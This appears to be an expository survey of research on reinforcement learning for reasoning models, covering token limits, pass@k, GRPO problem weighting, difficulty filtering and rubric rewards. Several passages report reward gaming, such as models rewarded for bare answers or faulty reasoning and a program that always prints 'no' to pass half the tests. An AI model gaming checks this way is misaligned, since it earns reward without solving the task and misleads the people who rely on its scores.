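A model usually has to answer within a limit on tokens, the words and pieces of words that it writes. If it reaches the limit before giving a final answer, the checker marks the attempt wrong, however good the reasoning was. A problem can therefore be borderline because the model sometimes makes mistakes on it, or because the model can solve it but often runs out of tokens.

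Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, used this distinction to study 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Yang compared each model with its version from before reinforcement learning, using 8 rollouts per problem on physics and math tests. Those earlier versions all already reasoned at length before answering.

The pass rate is the share of answers a model finishes, multiplied by the share of finished answers that are right. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its answers and gets half of those right, for a pass rate of 30%. If training raises the share it finishes to 90% and half are still right, the pass rate rises to 45% because the model finishes more answers. The pass rate would also rise to 45% if the model still finished 60% but got three-quarters of those right, and that gain would come from more reliable answers.

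Under tight limits of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, whether models finished within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in scores. This is partly because when some rollouts in a group run out of tokens and others reach the right answer, GRPO makes the shorter, successful ones more likely. Training with a short limit tends to shorten answers, but training with a long one can lengthen them, and models trained with a long limit often scored worse than their originals under a tight limit.

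Much of the gain from finishing disappears when the original model has a higher token limit. Yang picked problems on which a trained model finished more often and scored higher than the original at the 4,000-token limit. The original models scored 44% on these problems at that limit, and the trained models scored 68%. With about 64,000 tokens, the original models scored 80%. On problems picked the same way at 8,000 tokens, the original models rose from 38% to 59%, close to the trained models' 65%. Finishing sooner is useful to anyone who pays for tokens, but a tight limit can make a faster model look like a better reasoner.

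The results differ when each model is tested at the token limit used in its own training. Before training, 16 of the 20 models each finished at least 93% of their physics answers at that limit. For these models, training added an average of 3.2 percentage points through reliability and only 0.2 through finishing. The other four often ran out of tokens before training, and for them finishing added 7.8 points and reliability 0.2. That reliability figure is probably too low, because the problems a model can finish only after training tend to be harder. On problems the four models finished both before and after training, reliability added 2.1 points.

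To see how the trained model had become more reliable, Yang took 40 problems that the original model solved in one to four of its eight attempts and the trained model solved more often. A language model compared right and wrong answers to find the steps that made the difference. On 12 of the problems, the answers differed only in form or grading. On the other 28, the language model identified 26 decisive steps, all of which also appeared somewhere in the original model's answers. In 17 cases, the original model had written the step in a wrong answer but had not followed it through. Training seems to have made the model use these steps more consistently.

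### Can training reach new problems?

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts solves a problem, gives rare successes much more weight than the average pass rate does. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another 1% of the time. Its average pass rate is about 26%, but its average pass@256 is about 96%, because 256 attempts will probably include a success on the second problem too. If training raises the pass rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, the average pass rate rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%.

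*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math, coding and image problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

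Low weights offer a partial explanation, because rare solutions may earn too little reward to withstand interference from other problems.

Lucky guesses could also inflate the original models' scores at large k. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading answers to the hardest grade-school math problems that each model had solved. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so guessing was not the main explanation on this test. Lucky guesses are also unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

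Yang looked for new abilities with a different measure, called "reach." It is the trained model's score on problems that the original model finished but got wrong in all eight attempts, minus the original model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight. The subtraction matters because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

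Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four tests. Because reach is a net figure, a small value could hide real gains offset by losses. Yang therefore checked 144 cases in physics where only the trained model had solved the problem. In most of them, the original model also solved the problem when given more attempts, or the trained model's advantage disappeared in new samples. Some of the rest were due to the form of the answer. Only five remained as real differences in physics.

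However, this definition of reach may exclude some real gains. If the original model never solved a problem but ran out of tokens on at least one attempt, any improvement counts toward finishing or reliability instead. Such problems supplied about a tenth of the gain for models whose originals usually finished, and about a third for the others. Of these problems, the original models solved fewer than half of the ones the trained models got right, even with 64,000 tokens.

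### Longer training

The best evidence for new abilities comes from long training runs. The developers of ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, reported that it expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang tested ProRL v2, a later version trained for 3,000 steps on data that included physics, and it accounted for two of the five real differences. If reach also counted problems that the original model never solved because it sometimes ran out of tokens, ProRL v2's reach would be 6.7 points, and no other model's would exceed 2.

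Longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough to extend a model's reach. Among the 16 models with a published number of training steps, those trained for longer had hardly more reach than the others. ProRL v2 also differed from them in its data and methods, so the comparison can't show why it succeeded.

Zhang and Zhang's 8,000-update GRPO run also kept its advantage at larger k than one might expect from Yue and colleagues' results. The table shows pass@k across five math tests with 1,506 problems.

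| Attempts per problem (k) | Original model | After GRPO | GRPO's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 23.3 |
| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 17.5 |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 14.0 |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 10.3 |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 6.7 |

The trained model solved more problems than the original even with 32 attempts, so in this test training had not narrowed the set of problems it could solve. But its lead fell by about 3.6 points each of the last two times the number of attempts doubled. If that continued, the original would catch up at around 128 attempts, which is within the range where Yue and colleagues saw original models pull ahead, so the two results may be compatible. Zhang and Zhang also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, so some of GRPO's lead could come from finishing more answers within that limit.

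None of these studies covers a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and most of the models are far smaller. The studies are better evidence of what published training methods usually do than of the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

### Why hard problems gain so little

Models may improve slowly on hard problems because those problems get little weight in training. If that were the only cause, a model would eventually solve them with enough training. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this idea by making every group contain one right answer and seven wrong ones. They sampled 32 answers per problem, kept 8, and reused an earlier right answer when none of the new ones was right. Hard and easy problems then had the same weight whenever they appeared.

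The unlearnable problems still lagged behind the learnable ones. This suggests that low weight isn't the full explanation, although the same gain in skill would add less to a pass rate of 4% than to one of 7%. Loosening GRPO's limits on large changes also made no difference.

For other problems, the model may never find a right answer during training. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, each problem came up about 6.7 times, so the model attempted it roughly 53 times. At a pass rate of 1%, it would have a 58% chance of never succeeding. They later gave their model 128 attempts at each of 218 hard problems that had earned no reward in at least one run. It solved 116 of them at least once, so it had been capable of solving many of the problems.

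Yang's small training experiment suggests that repeated successes can help, but only on the problems used in training. Yang repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 60 hard physics problems, and its pass rate on them rose from 10% to 28%. It did no better on 293 other hard problems or on a separate test set.

A third possibility is that the model lacks a skill the problem requires, so even frequent rewards don't help. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on unlearnable problems, with 64 rollouts each, and its scores did not improve meaningfully. They also trained the half-billion-parameter model to imitate 800 correct solutions from a larger one. It improved on easy and learnable problems but not on unlearnable ones. Low weight can't explain that failure, because imitation doesn't require the model to find a right answer first.

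Some rewards also went to bad reasoning. One problem asked for the volume of a three-dimensional region. The model described the region as a square, calculated an area of 256, and multiplied it by an unexplained one-eighth to get the correct answer, 32. GRPO would make this response more likely, but its reasoning would not work on other problems. When Chen and colleagues had another language model rate the reasoning behind correct answers, the reasoning for unlearnable problems scored lower than for learnable ones, and the gap widened during training.

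This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding that models usually had at least one valid solution to each of the hardest problems they solved. Chen and colleagues instead rated a sample of all the correct answers, which can include many lucky ones even when the model also has a valid solution.

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the missing skills indirectly, by having a stronger model write similar problems and break the originals into smaller parts. Their model learned to solve the parts, but this hardly helped it solve the original problems. With very long training, its scores on some unlearnable problems jumped, but its accuracy on new problems fell, so it had probably memorized the answers.

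They argue that the model represents these problems badly. Their evidence is that the updates from its correct answers pointed in unusual directions compared with those from other problems. Chakma and colleagues found that part of this difference came from having fewer correct answers to average. In the original comparison, updates from easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those from unlearnable ones. With equal numbers of correct answers, the ratio fell to about 1.5. A real difference seems to remain, but matching the numbers meant leaving out many of the hardest problems, so the cause is still unknown.

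## What happens when the reward, the weights or the problems are changed

If low weight holds back learning on hard problems, raising the weight or making those problems easier to solve during training should help. Researchers have tried both. They have also done the opposite and trained only on borderline problems, which has raised average scores.

### Giving every problem the same weight

The most direct test is to remove GRPO's problem weight and change nothing else. Li and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 40,000 math problems and 8 rollouts per problem. Without the weight, the share of problems the model always failed fell faster, and the share it always solved rose faster. Removing the weight at least doubles the size of the raw updates, but Li and colleagues used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales updates and would cancel most of that difference.

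One would expect both changes when training shifts from the middle of the difficulty range toward the two ends. They are weaker evidence of a higher average score. If five problems in a hundred went from never solved to solved 10% of the time, and another five went from solved 90% of the time to always solved, the counts of never-solved and always-solved problems would both improve, but the average would rise by only one point.

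Li and colleagues' full method, DisCO, did raise the average on six math tests, to 53.3% compared with 45.7% for GRPO. But besides giving all problems equal weight, it drops GRPO's clipping (a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a word) and concentrates on the wrong answers the model is most likely to give. When the researchers put clipping back into a simpler version with equal weights, that version did worse, so at least part of the gain did not come from the weights.

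The same tests included Dr. GRPO, whose weights are less equal than GRPO's. It scored 44.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 57.5% and GRPO scored 59.2%. Unequal weights could explain the gaps, but the gaps are small and Dr. GRPO also treats long answers differently.

### More weight on hard problems

Heckel and colleagues gave hard problems more weight than easy ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining six given numbers to make 952. Before training, the model solved about 2.5% of them. The table shows how much weight each of six schemes gives a hard problem (p = 0.1) relative to a medium one (p = 0.5) and an easy one (p = 0.9).

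| Problem weight | Hard relative to middling | Hard relative to easy | Final test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(1 − p) | 0.36 | 1 | about 74% |
| √(p(1 − p)), as in GRPO | 0.6 | 1 | about 74% |
| Equal | 1 | 1 | about 74% |
| 0.5 up to p = 0.5, then as in GRPO | 1 | 1.7 | about 80% |
| √(1 − p) | 1.3 | 3 | about 80% |
| 1 − p | 1.8 | 9 | about 80% |

Equal weights did no better than GRPO here. Equal weighting and the fourth row's scheme both treat hard and medium-difficulty problems alike, but only the fourth row's scheme gives less weight to problems the model has nearly solved. Reducing the weight on easy problems may therefore matter as much as increasing it on hard ones.

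The three successful schemes also use groups in which every answer is wrong, making all those answers less likely. When Heckel and colleagues switched this off in one scheme, training became less stable and the score fell, though it stayed above GRPO's.

All six weightings performed similarly for the first 150 to 200 steps. The first three then leveled off, while the others kept improving on the many hard problems that remained. In a second experiment, a model that initially solved 1.3% of grade-school math problems also did slightly better with extra weight on hard problems. Almost every group failed completely at first, so the researchers had to ignore these groups for the first 50 or 100 steps to keep them from dominating training.

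The choice of weights made no real difference for two models that were already fairly good at math. On one of the training sets, few problems with low but nonzero pass rates were left by the middle of training, so giving them extra weight could change little.

Heckel and colleagues' theory suggests why the starting point matters. They treat a problem's pass rate, p, as rising at a speed proportional to p(1 − p) times a multiplier that the developer chooses. The multiplier's total over the whole rise is fixed, so making it larger at one stage means making it smaller at another. If every update takes the same compute, GRPO's multiplier, 1/√(p(1 − p)), reaches the goal soonest. But when p is small, the model needs about 1/p rollouts to find one right answer. If the compute per update rises in proportion, the best multiplier is 1/(p√(1 − p)), which gives each problem a weight of √(1 − p).

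By these formulas, raising a problem's pass rate from 3% to 90% would take about 29% more effort with GRPO's weights than with the best weights. If every update takes the same effort, though, GRPO's weights are better, and weighting by √(1 − p) would take about 10% longer than GRPO to raise the pass rate from 10% to 90%. The theory treats each problem separately, so it leaves out any help or harm from learning on other problems.

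Liao and colleagues moved weight the other way, toward problems that the model solves more than half the time. They also penalized large changes in how the model answers problems it has just solved in every rollout. Together these changes improved both pass@1 and pass@k on three math tests. These results are compatible with Heckel and colleagues' because the two groups started from different models. A model that fails almost everything has the most to gain on hard problems, while one with many nearly solved problems can gain by learning to solve them reliably and keeping what it has learned.

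### Training only on borderline problems

Bae and colleagues strengthened GRPO's preference for problems of middling difficulty. The model tried each problem 16 times, and they kept the problem only if its pass rate fell within a chosen range. They drew new problems until they had 16 for the next update. Each update used as many rollouts as before, but more of them were informative.

A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% on five math tests without a filter, 27.3% when the filter removed only zero-variance groups, and 30.1% when it kept only problems with pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 39.6% to 41.8% with the same range.

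Bae and colleagues also broke down the smaller model's results on MATH-500 by difficulty. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

| Difficulty level | Problems | Solved without a filter | Solved with the 0.3–0.7 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43 | 38 | 36 |
| 2 | 90 | 71 | 75 |
| 3 | 105 | 75 | 83 |
| 4 | 128 | 61 | 71 |
| 5 (hardest) | 134 | 41 | 43 |

Most of the gain came at levels 3 and 4. The changes at the lowest and highest levels, two problems lost and two gained, could easily be chance. One would expect this pattern if training on borderline problems mainly helps with problems of similar difficulty. The last column adds up to 61.6%, but the main results give 64.6% for the same filter, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs.

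Some of the other results are hard to explain. Removing only the problems that the model always solved lowered the average to 24.2%, even though the model can learn nothing about correctness from them. Removing only those it always failed lowered the average to 24.9%, yet removing both kinds raised it. Differences of two points may therefore be mostly chance. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more right answer there raises the overall average by about 0.7 points.

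The main argument for filtering is that it saves compute. Filtered training exceeded ordinary GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the updates, and often in less time. But with the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.6, so many rollouts were spent on rejected problems that training took longer overall.

A second argument is that filtering does not necessarily exclude hard problems permanently. Bae and colleagues tested the problems chosen at each stage of training on a fixed version of the model, and the later ones were harder for it. As the trained model improved, problems that had once been too hard entered the range that the filter keeps.

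Li and colleagues disagree with this use of computing. They argue that when only one answer in ten is right, the model should use the opportunity to learn from that answer. They also want the model to keep learning from a problem it solves nine times in ten, because it still makes mistakes.

Part of the dispute is about the goal. Concentrating on problems of medium difficulty is often sensible for a developer who wants the highest average score from a fixed amount of computing. But it neglects important problems when the developer needs a skill that appears only in very hard ones, or reliability on easy ones. Passing over a training problem matters only because of what the model fails to learn, whereas passing over a child also harms the child.

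Developers can combine the two approaches. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zyphra trained a small reasoning model. The first stage of reinforcement learning used problems with earlier pass rates of at most 75%, and most had much lower rates. The next stage used 400 puzzle generators. Zyphra set each generator's difficulty so that the model would solve about half the puzzles, raised it when the model solved more than 70%, and lowered it when the model solved none.

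Within these stages, Zyphra divided each answer's advantage by the group's average reward, which weights each problem by 1 − p. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1 then gets nearly twice the weight of one at 0.5, although groups with no right answer still get none. Zyphra thus selected problems within the model's reach and favored the harder ones. The report doesn't test the stages separately, so it shows what developers do but not how much each choice helps.

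### When a hard problem teaches the wrong lesson

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) casts doubt on the assumption behind extra weight, that a rare right answer is worth learning from. The researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts and trained on each group separately. Problems of medium difficulty helped most, easy ones gave smaller but steady gains, and hard ones helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set.

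Some problems with a low pass rate may still be worth keeping. In another comparison, the researchers trained on problems that the model had solved at least once in two, four or eight attempts. Allowing more attempts added harder problems to the set, and performance almost always improved. It also made the set larger, which may explain some of the gain. The "hard" group, by contrast, consisted of problems that the model had not solved in any of the eight attempts.

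The researchers then trained copies of a model on one problem each, using ten problems from each group. Training on an easy or medium-difficulty problem usually preserved or improved scores on other problems. Training on a hard problem had unpredictable effects. Some hard problems led to a large improvement, while others left the model worse than before training, often after a slow decline.

Some of the harmful problems rewarded shortcuts. On one geometry problem, the model wrote the correct answer, 40, without any reasoning. The checker accepted it, so training made bare answers more likely. Giving such a problem extra weight would reinforce this habit even more.

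### Bringing hard problems within reach

Another way to help a model learn from a hard problem is to make the problem easier without changing the answer. In *Cog-DRIFT*, Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took problems that a model had failed 64 times out of 64 and rewrote them in three ways: with four possible answers, with ten, or with part of the answer filled in. If the answer was 101, the third version might show the first digit and two blanks. The model still had to write out the full answer, not just choose a letter.

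Each problem began in its easiest form. Once the model got at least half its attempts right, the problem moved to the next form, ending with the original. The table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on the original problems. The averages cover six tests, including one made up of never-solved problems in their original form.

| | Qwen3-4B, never-solved problems | Qwen3-4B, average | Llama-3.2-3B, never-solved problems | Llama-3.2-3B, average |
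|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.9% | 0% | 13.2% |
| GRPO on the original problems | 6.4% | 33.9% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Cog-DRIFT | 10.1% | 40.9% | 8.6% | 17.7% |

The problems were chosen because the model had failed each of them 64 times, which is partly why the starting score is zero. The model would probably solve a few of them on a new test, but that could explain only about one point of the 8 to 10 point rise.

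GRPO on the original problems made both models worse on average. Cog-DRIFT improved the average, so at least some of what the models learned was useful elsewhere. There is less evidence that Cog-DRIFT lets a model solve entirely new kinds of problems. With 128 attempts per problem, Qwen solved one more problem out of 30 on each of two competition tests, a 3.3-point rise in pass@k.

Training on both forms seems to work better than training on either alone. In a simpler experiment without the gradual progression, training on four-choice and fill-in versions together raised the score on one hard test from 15.7% to 18.4%, while neither form alone made much difference. The four-choice form alone may reward guessing, since a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The fill-in version leaves more of the answer for the model to work out.

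The researchers also found that many hard problems were flawed. Of 8,922 problems that Qwen never solved, a stronger model, GPT-5.4, judged about a third to be incomplete or unanswerable. Some referred to missing figures, and others had the wrong answer on file. The researchers kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's majority answer over three attempts matched the one on file. That rule probably also removed some sound problems that were too hard for GPT-5.4.

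Llama scored 32.2% on a standard math test after training on the 958 problems, but 24.2% after training on all 8,922. Qwen's score hardly changed. Neglecting the hardest part of an unchecked dataset may therefore help some models more than it hurts them.

### Making solved problems borderline again

A problem that a model almost always solves can also become borderline if the model has to continue from part of a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues took the 2,147 problems that their model had solved almost, but not quite, every time. For each one, they found a wrong answer, cut it off partway and had the model continue from there. They tried nine cutting points and chose the one that brought the pass rate closest to 50%.

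They trained with Dr. GRPO, which gives a problem solved 124 times out of 128 about an eighth the weight it gives one solved half the time. The table shows the average score on five math tests after training on different sets of problems.

| Training problems | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.6% |
| Nearly solved problems, unchanged | 40.7% |
| Nearly solved problems, starting from wrong partial answers | 44.5% |
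| Same number of new problems with pass rates near 0.5 | 44.0% |

The second and third rows use the same problems, which makes this one of the cleanest tests of the mechanism. The model learned almost nothing from the unchanged problems, but it did learn from them when it started from its own incorrect partial answers. New problems with middling pass rates produced nearly the same gain without any partial answers, which suggests that the pass rate was the main factor, though practice at recovering from errors might also be useful whatever the pass rate.

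The target pass rate mattered little. Aiming for 25% gave an average of 44.2%, and aiming for 75% gave 43.9%. This fits the theory, because the weight at those pass rates is three-quarters of its maximum. Cutting off every wrong answer halfway, without measuring any pass rates, gave 44.3% and required much less computing.

When given the start of a wrong answer, the model trained with this method recovered more often than models trained in other ways. A mild side effect was that it benefited less from being given the start of a correct answer, apparently because it had learned to rely less on the preceding text. Adding the dataset's 2,898 less thoroughly solved problems to the training data reduced the average to 42.3%.

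### Partial credit and its faults

All these methods keep the pass-fail reward. Another option is to replace it with a score that gives partial credit. Suppose a good medical answer must meet ten criteria and a model meets each one 70% of the time, independently. Only about 3% of its answers would meet all ten, and about 80% of groups of eight answers would contain no perfect answer. The model would learn nothing from those groups under a pass-fail reward, but scoring each criterion would usually distinguish better answers from worse ones.

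Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. A large language model judged each answer against a list of criteria, and a formula combined the results into one score. Accuracy on 500 heart-related test questions rose from 36.2% for the original 14-billion-parameter model to 50.2% after training, close to the 50.8% of a much larger model. A clinician rated 61% of the responses acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The graded score, an earlier stage of supervised training and the choice of data all contributed to the gain, so it is unclear how much of it came from partial credit.

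Graded scores depend on the list of criteria being right. An example in the study gives −2 points for "Avoids providing unsafe medication instructions". The scoring rule adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, so a safe answer would lose two points. This may be a slip in the example, but the same mistake in real training data would reward dangerous advice. Even with correct criteria, an answer can earn points for meeting minor ones while missing the one that matters most to the patient.

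GRPO adds another difficulty because it divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the differences between scores. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are wrong, but one also loses 0.2 points for a formatting mistake. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.9, the same as if it were the only wrong answer in a group of right ones. When all the answers are equally correct, a small bonus for style can therefore have as much influence as correctness has on other problems.

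*Cog-DRIFT* gave up to 0.2 points for putting the final answer in the required format, so when every answer to a problem was wrong, only formatting could earn reward. This could help explain why training with GRPO on never-solved problems harmed the models.

Code could earn partial credit for the share of tests it passes. This would reward real progress, but if half the tests expect the answer "no", a program that always prints "no" would earn half the points without solving anything. Washbourne and colleagues instead kept right-or-wrong rewards and added smaller tasks, in which the model had to predict a program's output, rebuild a program from examples of what it does, or find an input that exposes a bug. Like the separate skills that earned Tanzanian teachers their bonuses, these tasks give the model several cutoffs to reach rather than a single distant one.

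For instructions in ordinary conversation, the reward combined a cutoff with a graded score. An automatic check first tested whether the response followed the instruction. If it did, another model graded its quality. Otherwise the reward was zero, however well written the response was.
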